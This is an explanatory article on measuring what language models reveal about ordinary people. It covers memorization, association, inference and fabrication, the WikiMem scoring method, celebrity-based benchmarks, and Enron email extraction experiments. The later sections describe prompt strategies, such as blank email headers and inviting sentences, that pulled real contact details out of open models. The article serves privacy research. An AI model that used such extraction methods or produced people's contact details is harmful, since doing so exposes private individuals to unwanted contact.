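# Measuring what language models reveal about ordinary people

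## What a model can reveal about a person, and who counts as ordinary

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting how a passage continues. Its developers train it on text gathered largely from the web. That text mentions politicians and film stars, and also millions of people who once sold a boat, signed a petition or answered a question on a hobby forum. Privacy researchers try to measure what a model can disclose about ordinary people like these, and how much of it is true.

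*ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) describes a small trial in May 2026 in which Novak, a journalist, asked five chatbots for Novak's own phone number. Four refused. ChatGPT gave a former number that Novak had kept for many years, and then a former home address. Both seem to have come from a PDF of a public-records request that Novak filed in 2016. When Novak asked for another number in California, ChatGPT gave one that belonged to a different person with the same name. Other cases surfaced that year. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports on a man who gets calls meant for cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies because Gemini and ChatGPT gave out his number.

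Anecdotes like these don't show how common such disclosures are. To measure that, a researcher would need to draw up a list of people in advance, ask the same questions about each of them, and count the many about whom the model discloses nothing. The researcher would also need each person's real number, because a chatbot can produce a plausible one for anyone, and a way to tell whether the number came from the model itself or from a page it had just opened. The result would still depend on who was on the list, because a journalist's name appears on the web far more often than most people's names do.

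### What the weights hold and what a search fetches

Developers cut training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training reduces the sum of −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over all positions. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model could score perfectly on this task by memorizing what follows every prefix in its training data. Large models fall far short of this. On average, they predict their training text only slightly better than new text, but they still memorize some passages.

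*Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) reports substantial numbers of birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text that many developers use to train language models.

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) contrasts language models with search engines. A search engine's index points to documents elsewhere, so an operator can cut the link between a name and a page by deleting an entry. A model's information is spread across its weights with no link back to the source, so no one can look up a page in them. But *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), a study of copyright, relays the argument that if a model can emit nearly a gigabyte of its training data, the weights must contain that data in some form. Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output text that had since disappeared from the web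 pages it came from.

Regulators disagree about whether a model trained on personal data itself contains personal data. According to Staufer, the data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark argue that weights hold statistical relations between tokens, not personal data. The European Data Protection Board holds that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". In its view, the answer depends on whether someone could extract the data by reasonably likely means, and whoever is responsible for the model must assess this.

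Many chatbots also search the web and compose answers from the pages they find, which is apparently how Novak's old number turned up. Such a disclosure depends on what is online that day, and it can happen to someone who never appeared in the training data. A test that leaves web search on therefore measures the model and the web together.

### Four kinds of disclosure

Wenna Tarbrook is an invented piano tuner in a small Cornish harbour town. A choir's website has the line "to book a tuning, ring Wenna Tarbrook on", followed by her mobile number. The local newspaper has mentioned her trade a few dozen times. She also posts on a gardening forum under another name.

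Suppose a tester gives a model the words that come before the number on the choir's page, and the model continues with the exact number. This is called regurgitation, which means output that repeats a personal detail from the training text word for word. It shows that the detail is in the weights, but it is less of a threat to Wenna, because anyone who can supply the choir's exact wording has probably already seen the number on the page.

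Suppose the tester gives the model only the name Wenna Tarbrook and asks what she does, and the model answers that she tunes pianos. This is association, meaning the model links a fact to a person's name and can produce it when given the name alone. Staufer writes such facts as triples of person, property and value, in this case (Wenna Tarbrook, occupation, piano tuner).

Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, were the first to separate the two abilities. They tested GPT-Neo, an open model whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron, on 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses. Given the 200 tokens that preceded an address in the training data, the largest version completed 8.80% of the addresses correctly. With prompts that included the owner's name but gave no hint of the part after the @ sign, its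 best result was 1.24%, from a prompt that imitated the header of a forwarded email. GPT-Neo is small and old, so neither percentage is a guide to current systems. The gap matters more, because a tester who measured only completion from context would have overstated what a stranger who knew only a person's name could get.

An output can count as both regurgitation, which describes how it matches the training text, and association, which describes how little the prompt had to supply. If a model prompted with only Wenna's name gives her number digit for digit, it has regurgitated a detail that it also associates with her.

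A model can also infer a fact about a person, which means working it out from clues without having seen it stated in training. Suppose someone pastes in ten of the gardening posts, which mention salt wind, a regatta and a particular ferry, and the model names the town. Removing the choir's page from the training data would not prevent this. Staufer cites a 2023 experiment by Staab and colleagues in which large models predicted traits such as location, gender and income from Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy.

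Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers overrate the regurgitation of rarely seen text and neglect other privacy problems. They sorted 1,322 papers on AI privacy by the problem each addresses. Leakage of training data accounted for 48.4% of the papers, inference for 5.8%, and the gathering of scattered public facts through web search for 0.2%. These shares measure research attention, not harm, but they explain why there is much more evidence on ordinary people for some kinds of disclosure than for others.

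Lastly, the model might say falsely that Wenna teaches violin at a conservatory. Fabrication is a false detail that the model states about a real person, whom Wenna represents here. A fabrication can combine real facts in a false way. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 had produced a news report that attributed a real murder to someone who had been a victim of an unrelated shooting. In the clinic calls that Pérez Colomé described, the number given for the clinic was wrong, but it reached a real man's phone.

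The statements "she tunes pianos" and "she teaches violin" sound equally confident. Telling the association from the fabrication requires verified facts about Wenna, which are hard to find for a person with no encyclopedia entry.

### Extractable strings and training records

Regurgitation needs a definition that a tester can apply, and Carlini and colleagues supplied the standard one. A string s is extractable if some prompt makes s the model's most likely continuation. It is k-eidetic memorized if it is extractable and occurs in at most k examples in the training data X:

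|{x ∈ X : s ⊆ x}| ≤ k

"Eidetic" refers to photographic memory. Each GPT-2 training example was one web page, so if Wenna's phone number appears only on the choir's page and a prompt makes the model produce it, the number is 1-eidetic memorized. If three other sites copied that page, it is 4-eidetic memorized. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) still use this definition in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*. They explain that a model reproducing a common word is not a concern, but one reproducing a name and phone number from a handful of documents is.

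The definition counts the documents that contain a string, not the number of times the string occurs. Carlini and colleagues list nine random-looking strings that GPT-2 memorized from a single document each. The least repeated of them still occurred ten times within its document, and OpenAI ran GPT-2 through its training data about twelve times, so even that string came up roughly 120 times in training. A phone number that appears once on one page is therefore much harder to memorize than "memorized from one document" suggests.

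The words "some prompt" are also broad enough to include an instruction to repeat a given string, which would make every string extractable. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and avoid it by keeping their prompts short. The definition applies only to strings, so if the model learned Wenna's trade from forty differently worded sentences, there may be no single string to look for.

Membership inference means deciding, from a model's behaviour, whether a particular record was in its training data. The usual clue is that a model tends to assign higher probability to text it trained on. This difference is small for ordinary web text, which *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) attributes to the scale of the training data and the overlap between text inside and outside it. Al Sahili and colleagues report that most methods did little better than guessing on one benchmark, which drew its training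 and non-training text from the same collection. On several other benchmarks, a simple word-counting classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly without consulting the model, because the texts themselves differed in date or make-up.

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, test whether a model was trained on facts about a person, rather than on a particular text. They reason that someone like Wenna cares whether the model took in facts about her from scattered mentions, regardless of which pages those were on. Their best method for people reached an AUC of 0.97, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen person from the training data above a randomly chosen person outside it 97% of the time. Their theory assumes that the model has no web access and never produces correct facts about a person who was not in its training data. The second assumption is shaky because a model could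 correctly guess a birthplace from a Cornish first name. Even a reliable test would not address Wenna's main concern, whether a stranger can get her number out of the model.

### The long tail

How likely a model is to retain something about a person depends heavily on the exposure count, the number of times that person or fact appears in the training data. These counts are extremely uneven. In a corpus that names a million people, the most-mentioned person might appear a million times, the second half as often, the third a third as often, and so on, a pattern linguists call Zipf's law.

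| Rank by mentions | Number of people | Mentions per person | Share of all mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 52% |
| 1,001 to 100,000 | 99,000 | 10 to 999 | 32% |
| 100,001 to 1,000,000 | 900,000 | fewer than 10 | 16% |

Nine in ten people appear in the corpus fewer than ten times. This long tail accounts for about a sixth of the mentions, so sampling mentions at random, rather than people, will usually select someone well known.

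Real data have roughly this shape. In one news dataset that *KALA* (2022) examines, more than 20,000 of some 60,000 named entities (organizations and places as well as people) occur once, while CNN occurs about 20,000 times. Mentions are uneven even among celebrities. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) finds that a large collection of captioned web images mentions Donald Trump more than twice as often as any other celebrity.

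An exposure count means little without the size of the corpus. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) sorts people into four groups by how often they are mentioned in about 3.6 billion words of C4, and people in the lowest group have 5 to 19 mentions. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted names across the 7.4 trillion tokens of pretraining data for the open OLMo models, more than a thousand times as much text. At the same rate, a person with five mentions in the C4 sample would have several thousand in the OLMo data.

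How often a person is mentioned also differs from how often a particular fact about them is. Wenna's name might occur forty times and her number once. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) tracks both how often a term occurs and how often two terms occur together. Namesakes make both counts unreliable, because searching for a string doesn't separate two people called Matt Novak. A woman with a common name may seem to have thousands of mentions when none of them refer to her.

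### Ordinary, rarely mentioned, private

An ordinary person is someone who is not a public figure and about whom little has been published. Such people have a large stake in what can be found out about them. According to Staufer, private individuals file 84% of the requests Google receives to remove pages from search results under Europe's right to be forgotten.

A person's exposure count doesn't determine whether they are ordinary. If three hundred directory sites copy the choir's page, Wenna's number appears three hundred times and she is as ordinary as before. A bystander in a viral video may have thousands of mentions without becoming a public figure, though with so much in print about them they no longer fit the definition of ordinary. A low count doesn't make someone ordinary either, since a forgotten legislator can have an encyclopedia entry and hardly any mentions elsewhere. Everyone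 in *Embers of Autoregression*'s lowest group has a Wikipedia page.

Researchers who cannot see the training data often use fame as a stand-in for exposure, but this fails for people who are rarely mentioned. Mozafari and colleagues took the 200 least-mentioned and the 200 most-mentioned people from a random draw on Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. Across all 400, the rank correlation between Wikipedia page views and exposure counts was 0.820, but among the 200 least-mentioned it was 0.003. Some of that difference comes from the design, since combining two extremes inflates a correlation and narrowing the range shrinks it, but the correlation among the 200 most-mentioned was still 0.557. How often an entity occurs in Wikidata is also a poor measure of exposure. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compares those counts with counts in Dolma, an open training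 corpus, and finds a correlation of only 0.29. Both studies cover only people and things with a database entry, and Wenna does not have one.

Whether a fact is private is a separate question, and the answer depends more on the fact and its setting than on the person. Wenna's trade is painted on her van. Her phone number was meant for people who wanted a piano tuned. Carlini and colleagues borrow the idea of contextual integrity and count it as a privacy violation when a model reproduces contact details outside the setting in which their owner shared them, even if the details were never secret. A film star's profession is public, but their home address usually isn't. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* tests Meta's Llama 3.2 by asking for the birthdays, email addresses and home addresses of 28 public figures, including actors, athletes and federal judges. These kinds of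 fact are sensitive, but the people have far higher exposure counts than a piano tuner will ever have.

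## Tests built on famous people

Verified facts for a test are easiest to get for people with an encyclopedia entry, because Wikipedia and Wikidata provide them in machine-readable form. The facts are also already public, so researchers can publish the questions and answers without exposing a private person. In *Can Language Models Be Instructed to Protect Personal Information?*, Chen, Mendes and colleagues (2023) give this reason for using public figures in their benchmark (a standard set of test questions), PrivQA, but concede that this choice makes the test slightly less realistic.

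Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) built *RWKU* for a different purpose, to compare methods of unlearning, which try to remove particular facts from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Unlearning can only be tested on facts the model already knows, so they started from a list of famous people, took the 200 with the most Wikipedia page views, and had GPT-4 write questions from the Wikipedia pages. They then kept only the questions that Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, already answered correctly. This filter suits their purpose, but because it removes the questions Llama got wrong, a high score on RWKU before unlearning is no evidence of how much models retain about people in general.

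Researchers still choose their subjects this way. *RepSelect* (2026) tests a new unlearning method on the first ten people in RWKU, and *Learning to Refuse*, by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, uses 2,492 people from Wikipedia. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) uses 995 of the people with the most-viewed English Wikipedia pages. Nearly nine in ten of them come from film and television, sports, music or politics.

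### How WikiMem scores a fact

Most such benchmarks score a model's answers to questions as right or wrong. WikiMem, which Staufer introduced in 2025, instead compares the probability a model assigns to a true statement with the probabilities it assigns to false ones, so it can detect weak associations that would rarely show up in the model's answers.

The method starts from a triple such as (Wenna Tarbrook, occupation, piano tuner). Staufer took the properties that Wikidata records for people and kept the 243 that at least 100 people had. They range from occupation and spouse to blood type and criminal convictions. Each property has a template sentence with gaps for the name and the value, plus ten rewordings that a language model wrote. Each also has 100 values from other people's entries, such as "nurse" and "carpenter", as false alternatives.

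The tester puts the name and one candidate value into a template and computes the negative log-likelihood of the sentence:

NLL(h, v) = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here h is the person, v is the value and w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the sentence. Training reduces this same quantity, and the lower it is, the higher the probability the model assigns to the sentence. The tester repeats the calculation for every candidate.

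Picking the candidate with the lowest NLL would not work, because "teacher" is a likely occupation for anyone and "piano tuner" is an unlikely one. Staufer therefore also computes the NLL with "this person" in place of the name, and looks at how much the name improves on that baseline. A name can also favour some values merely because of how it looks or sounds, so a second correction subtracts the average improvement that similar-looking names produce:

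s(h, v) = [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h, v)] − α · meanₕ′ [NLL(h₀, v) − NLL(h′, v)]

In this formula, h₀ is "this person", h′ runs over the similar names, and α sets the weight of the second correction. Staufer uses α = 1.

The invented numbers below show the calculation for Wenna's occupation, with three false alternatives instead of 100. They cover only the occupation's tokens, because the rest of the sentence adds the same amount to every candidate in a column.

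| Candidate | NLL, "this person" | NLL, Wenna | Average NLL, similar names | Gain from Wenna's name | Gain from similar names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano tuner | 11.0 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Teacher | 5.0 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Boatbuilder | 9.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 | −0.1 |
| Nurse | 5.5 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

On NLL alone, "teacher" ranks first. After the "this person" correction, "boatbuilder" narrowly leads, because a Cornish-looking name makes a trade by the sea more likely. The similar names raise "boatbuilder" just as much as the real name does, but they raise "piano tuner" far less. The second correction therefore puts "piano tuner", the true answer, first.

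With α = 1, the "this person" terms cancel, and the score is the average NLL for the similar names minus the NLL for the real one (9.9 − 7.4 = 2.5 for "piano tuner"). The result then depends on whether the similar names carry the same cultural cues as the real name. Staufer's examples for Jane Doe are "Enaj Doe" and "Jane Eod". Scrambling a name like this may destroy the cultural cues whose effect the correction is supposed to remove.

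The table also shows that a fact can rank first without being a likely answer. The NLL of 7.4 for "piano tuner" corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 1,600, and the 4.6 for "teacher" to about 1 in 100. Someone who asked this model for Wenna's occupation would get "teacher" far more often than "piano tuner". WikiMem would still correctly record an association, because her name makes "piano tuner" about 37 times as likely as "this person" does.

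The last step combines the 11 templates. Staufer and Morehouse (2026) write in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* that WikiMem counts a fact as memorized if a true value ranks first in most of the templates. If "piano tuner" came first in seven of the 11, Wenna's trade would count as memorized. Staufer (2025) instead reports the average share of templates in which a true value ranks first, and Wenna's trade would enter that average as 64%.

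The result depends heavily on the rule for counting a fact as memorized. For 100 well-known people, Llama 3.1 8B had an average share of 38.8%, but the share rose to more than 80% when a fact counted as memorized if any one template succeeded. Staufer notes that this looser rule may be closer to European data protection law, where the test is whether someone could obtain the data by reasonably foreseeable means.

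Staufer also tested 100 lesser-known people and got an average share of 22.4% from the same model. Both groups came from Wikidata, sorted by a combination of page views, article length and number of language editions. The test covered occupation, languages, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. The gap between the groups appeared in every model, but its size is hard to interpret because a person with several recorded occupations passes if any of them ranks first, and well-known people may have more recorded values. Larger models did not always score higher. Llama 3.1 70B, which has almost nine times as many weights as the 8B version, reached only 18.7% for the lesser-known group.

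### Two letters in place of an answer

WikiMem needs the probability of every token in a sentence the tester wrote. Commercial chatbot interfaces provide, at most, probabilities for text the model generates. Asking the chatbot to repeat the tester's sentence would not help, because the probabilities would mostly reflect the instruction to repeat it.

Staufer and Morehouse avoided this problem by turning each probe into a completion task. They cut the true answer to its first two characters, so the model might receive "Wenna Tarbrook's occupation is pi" and an instruction to return only the corrected last word. They also sent the sentence with each of 20 random two-letter fragments in place of the true one, instead of using WikiMem's 100 false alternatives. With five wordings and one true answer, each fact requires 5 × (1 + 20) = 105 requests.

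A program then ranks the answers by how often each one appears and how probable the model rated it. When a model's interface gives no probabilities, each answer counts as one vote, or zero if the model gives the same answer for "this person". The method often cuts longer answers to their first word, so "New York" may come back as "New".

The true fragment gives away part of the answer, and how much it gives away depends on the property. A model could complete "pi" as "pilot" or "pianist", but if the property is sex, "fe" leaves almost no option except "female". The comparison with "this person" removes some of this advantage.

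Staufer and Morehouse also varied the number of random fragments between 0 and 50 and found that the memorization rate for famous people stayed between 53.0% and 54.1%. They concluded that 20 fragments were enough. But with no random fragments, every request contained the first two characters of a true answer. The nearly constant rate therefore also suggests that adding random fragments does little to draw the model away from the true one.

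### Famous people and invented names

Staufer and Morehouse ran this test on eight models, using 50 properties and the names of 100 public figures with extensive Wikipedia coverage and 100 invented people. They made the invented names by recombining common first and last names of different origins and filtering out overlaps with real people. Only the public figures have accuracy scores, because an invented person has no true birthplace. To compare the two sets, they used confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when a model's answers to the various probes converge on one value.

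Confidence was high for the public figures and consistently lower for the invented names, although the difference was small for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B. This is good evidence that the method detects something specific to well-documented people. But the way the invented names were built may explain part of the difference. They paired a first name from one country with a surname from another, which gives conflicting clues about native language and citizenship and could lower confidence even for a model that was only guessing from names. Invented names with both parts from the same country would make a stricter comparison.

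Accuracy for the public figures varied widely between models, and even the best model fell well short of a full and accurate account of these people, whose lives are widely documented online. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a model's selected answers that match a true value, and recall, the share of true values that those answers cover. Grok-3, from xAI, had the highest F1 at 0.54, followed by GPT-5 at 0.47. Two small open models had the lowest scores, Qwen3 4B at 0.19 and Ministral 8B at 0.16.

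The differences between properties were larger still. The big commercial models had precision above 0.9 for sex and native language, but often below 0.1 for net worth. A high score for sex is weak evidence of memory, because a model can usually guess it from a first name. The name of a person's mother is much harder to guess, and Grok-3's precision for it was 0.71, compared with 0.02 for Ministral. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the commercial models often exceeded 0.8 for public figures' religion, party membership and sexual orientation.

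Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. For the websites a person has accounts on, average confidence was about 0.57 and precision about 0.02. For handedness, many models kept answering "ambidextrous". Phone numbers were among the five most precise properties for three models and among the five least precise for four others. Models often answered only "+1", the country code for the United States and Canada, so a high score on phone numbers doesn't necessarily mean that a model produced anyone's full number.

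Some of the errors came from the marking. GPT-5 gave "Japan" as the residence of the artist Katsushika Hokusai, and the program marked this wrong because Wikidata lists Uraga, which is in Japan. It also marked "doctorate" wrong where the recorded degree was "Doctor of Philosophy". Accuracy on such properties is probably higher than the scores.

Wenna, who has a few dozen mentions in a local newspaper, falls somewhere between the public figures and the invented names, and the comparison has no data on people like her. Staufer and Morehouse later had volunteers test their own names, which provides ground truth for people without an encyclopedia entry.

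### Popularity and recall

Some people with Wikipedia pages are far better known than others, and researchers have used this variation to study how models handle rarer subjects. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that models answered a question more accurately when more training documents mentioned both its subject and its answer. It estimated that models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

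Models have grown much larger since then, but they still do worse on rare subjects. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), which covers rivers, natural disasters and car models, GPT-5's long answers scored between 0.74 and 0.88 for factual accuracy on popular subjects and between 0.50 and 0.63 on rare ones. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports the same pattern for biographies, with Llama 3.1 70B's claims correct much less often when they are about rarely mentioned people. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that models often answer questions about rare subjects with fluent false statements instead of expressing uncertainty. Lower recall for ordinary people may therefore come with more fabrication.

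Models also follow instructions to withhold information about people more reliably when those people are well known. Chen and colleagues told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 not to answer questions about certain groups, such as citizens of Italy. Each model drafted an answer, judged whether the question or answer concerned the group, and then reviewed its decision. GPT-4 withheld about 100% of answers about the best-known people in these groups and about 60% for the least-known. GPT-3.5 withheld about 80% and 20%, respectively.

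A likely reason is that a model can apply the rule to an Italian footballer only if it links the footballer's name to Italy. The measure counts any answer as a failure, even a false one, so it doesn't show how many true facts the models disclosed. But a developer who tested such a safeguard only on celebrities would have overestimated how well it protects everyone else.

The older explanation for poor recall of rare facts was that models had never stored them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the text that comes before it on the page. The model tried each of two versions of this task eight times and had to get more than half right on at least one version. They then tested whether the model could recall the fact without that text,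 using two questions that followed the order in which the page presents the fact and two that reversed it. The model had to get more than half of its attempts right on each question.

| Gemini 3 Pro, without reasoning first | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled | 63.3% | 84.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded nearly all the popular and less popular facts, and the two groups differed mostly in how well it recalled them. When the model could reason before answering, its recall rose by 20.1 percentage points for the less popular facts and 11.3 for the popular ones. So if a model fails to answer a privacy tester's question about a person, that is weak evidence that its weights lack the fact. A test that switches off reasoning may also miss facts that an ordinary user of the same model would get.

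The 94.5% figure covers facts from Wikipedia pages with few views, so it doesn't show how much models have encoded of what the web contains about obscure people. Mozafari and colleagues found that page views barely predict exposure counts among rarely mentioned people. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because developers are likely to favour it as training data, and they caution that their findings may not extend to other text. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed invented biographies into the web text used to train small models, and the models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Larger models may need fewer repetitions, but a fact from an encyclopedia is still much easier to learn than a number on a choir's website.

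### What carries over to ordinary people

The procedures for testing models on famous people carry over to ordinary people better than the resulting percentages do. A tester who had verified Wenna's trade could score it exactly as in the example above, with the same rewordings, false alternatives and similar names. The percentages carry over less well partly because facts about famous people appear in so many different sentences. An actor's birthplace turns up in interviews, obituaries, quizzes and fan pages, while Wenna's number may appear in a single line.

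The evidence on how much wording matters is mixed. Staufer's results depended heavily on whether one template or several had to succeed. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of rewording in 104 statistical tests. The two studies used different models and tasks, and some of Staufer's machine-written templates may have been awkward. Both studies relied on people or subjects with entries in Wikidata or Wikipedia, so neither shows what happens when the training data contain a fact in only one wording.

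The order of the question seems to affect recall. Among the facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when the question reversed it. The choir's page gives Wenna's name before her number, so asking for Wenna's number follows the page's order, and asking whose number it is reverses it. A test that asked only the reversed question might understate the risk to her.

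Models recall more about popular subjects, so results for famous people are a reasonable upper limit for everyone else on facts such as birthplace or occupation, which are more widely published for a film star than for a piano tuner. They are not a reliable upper limit for contact details. A piano tuner advertises her phone number, and business directories may copy it hundreds of times, while a film star tries to keep a home number off the web. The tuner's number could therefore have a much higher exposure count than the star's, and a model that fails to produce celebrities' phone numbers may still produce hers.

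Tests need facts that are easy to check, and this also affects who gets into them. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asks models for everything they can state about a subject, rather than a few chosen properties. It drew 10,000 subjects of all kinds from random Wikipedia articles, but excluded articles under 2,000 characters and subjects with fewer than ten statements in Wikidata. It also used a language model to screen out ambiguous names. These filters make the answers easier to verify, but together they remove many of the people who most resemble an ordinary person, including those who share a name with someone else.

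Checking was difficult even for the subjects that remained. Giordano and Razniewski compared each model's statements with a Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. In a sample of 100 subjects, 20 documents held on average only 55% of the information in 50. So a true statement can have no support in the documents and count against the model's precision. This would happen more often with Wenna, since much of what is true about her has never been online. If a model correctly stated where she learned her trade, a checker with only the choir's page and the local newspaper could not tell whether the statement was true or made up.

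## Extracting real people's contact details from training data

Contact details are easier to check than facts about someone's life. If a model writes a phone number, a tester who has the model's training data can search it to see whether the number is there. Researchers therefore often study regurgitation through email addresses and phone numbers, using open models whose training text is public.

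In the standard extraction test, the tester prompts a language model and lets it generate a continuation. A program picks out every string in the continuation that has the format of an email address or phone number, and the tester looks each one up in the training data. A string that matches a real address or number there is a verified extraction. The lookup is necessary because a model prompted with "please send an email to" will nearly always continue with something that looks like an address.

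Carlini and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on GPT-2. They generated text in bulk, picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorized and sent them to OpenAI, which found 604 of them in the training data. Sixteen of those contained private individuals' contact details. Huang and colleagues later tested models on the Enron emails, which are public, so anyone can check a model's output against them.

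### Enron as a test bed

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. According to *The Secret Sharer* (2018), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission released its employees' emails as part of an investigation. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the collection has more than 600,000 emails from 158 employees. Apart from a few executives, the people in them are mostly ordinary: office staff, business contacts, friends and relatives. The emails are also part of the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. The research group EleutherAI trained its GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia models on the Pile, so a tester can count how often an address occurs there and then see whether any of these models produces it.

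Enron's own email addresses follow the pattern firstname.lastname, so a model can construct one from an employee's name without having memorized it. Huang and colleagues therefore tested only addresses at other domains. Some newer benchmarks still have a similar weakness. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) derives each person's identifier from the part of their address before the @ sign, so the question contains much of the answer. However, it adds controlled variants to separate this effect from memorization.

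The emails also often repeat contact details, because a reply can include the earlier messages and their signatures. This repetition makes the details easier to extract than a number like Wenna's, which appears once on a choir's website.

### Address-like strings and verified addresses

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, ran the test on seven EleutherAI models with 70 million to 6 billion weights. Processing had removed some contact details from the Pile's copy of the Enron emails, so they used as ground truth only the 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appear in both that copy and the original emails.

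They used three kinds of prompt:

- a blank email header, with lines such as "From:" and "Subject:" left empty
- a sentence that invites a contact detail, such as one ending in "please send an email to"
- the first twelve words of a real training email that contains an address or number from the ground truth

Each run used one model, one kind of prompt and one random seed, with 5,000 prompts. Three seeds for each pairing of model and prompt type gave 63 runs and 315,000 outputs. The models generated up to 256 tokens per output, drawing each token at random from the 40 most probable. Each value counted once per run, however often the model wrote it. The search covered only the continuation, so that models got no credit for details already in the prompt.

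When prompted with the inviting sentences, GPT-Neo 1.3B wrote an average of 1,632 different address-like strings per run, of which 27 were in the ground truth. It also wrote 939 strings that looked like phone numbers, of which 15 were in the ground truth. Counting every string in the right format would therefore have given totals about 60 times as high as the verified ones.

Makhlouf and colleagues checked the other 1,605 address-like strings only against Enron values. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) estimate in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses, counting repeats. Some of the unmatched strings may belong to people who appear elsewhere in the Pile, so 27 is a lower bound on what the model leaked.

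A model that outputs a person's real email address hasn't necessarily memorized it, because it may have followed the company's address pattern. Makhlouf and colleagues count the output as a leak because it exposes the person's address in both cases. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) re-examines such leaks while controlling for cues in the prompt.

The table gives the average number of verified values per run. The number in each model's name is its approximate count of weights, in millions (M) or billions (B).

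| Model | Emails, blank header | Emails, inviting sentence | Emails, real opening | Phones, blank header | Phones, inviting sentence | Phones, real opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 7 | 0 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 0 | 14 | 15 | 1 | 12 |
| Pythia-410M | 88 | 3 | 75 | 45 | 7 | 35 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 172 | 27 | 163 | 58 | 15 | 58 |
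| Pythia-1.4B | 263 | 18 | 184 | 90 | 22 | 74 |
| GPT-J-6B | 374 | 114 | 413 | 76 | 59 | 180 |

Larger models leaked more. The Pythia models are the best evidence for this because EleutherAI trained them on the same data in the same order. With blank headers, the 1.4B version produced about 40 times as many real addresses as the 160M version, and the share of address-like strings that were verified was 0.3% for Pythia-70M, 4.1% for Pythia-1.4B and 7.5% for GPT-J. Each average comes from only three runs, so the smaller differences mean little. The 95% interval for GPT-J's average of 374 addresses is plus or minus 75.

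Blank headers worked about as well as real openings for extracting email addresses, probably because the headers look like the start of the emails in the training data. The real openings may also have helped less than expected because an email's first twelve words can be far from the address it contains. For phone numbers, GPT-J did much better with real openings.

None of these prompts asked for a particular person's details, so the experiment measures how much contact information someone could extract from a model if they didn't care whose it was. It doesn't test association, which is the model's ability to connect a person's name with their details. A stranger looking for Wenna's number would rely on that ability.

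### The effect of repetition

Makhlouf and colleagues also counted how often each address and number occurs in the training data. They then grouped the addresses and numbers by this count and recorded how many in each group the models had produced in at least one of the 63 runs.

| Occurrences in training data | Emails in group | Emails recovered | Rate | Phones in group | Phones recovered | Rate |
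|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% | 564 | 8 | 1.4% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% | 8,566 | 135 | 1.6% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% | 4,323 | 64 | 1.5% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% | 8,238 | 245 | 3.0% |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% | 4,146 | 264 | 6.4% |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% | 1,425 | 375 | 26.3% |
| All | 86,689 | 1,843 | 2.1% | 27,262 | 1,091 | 4.0% |

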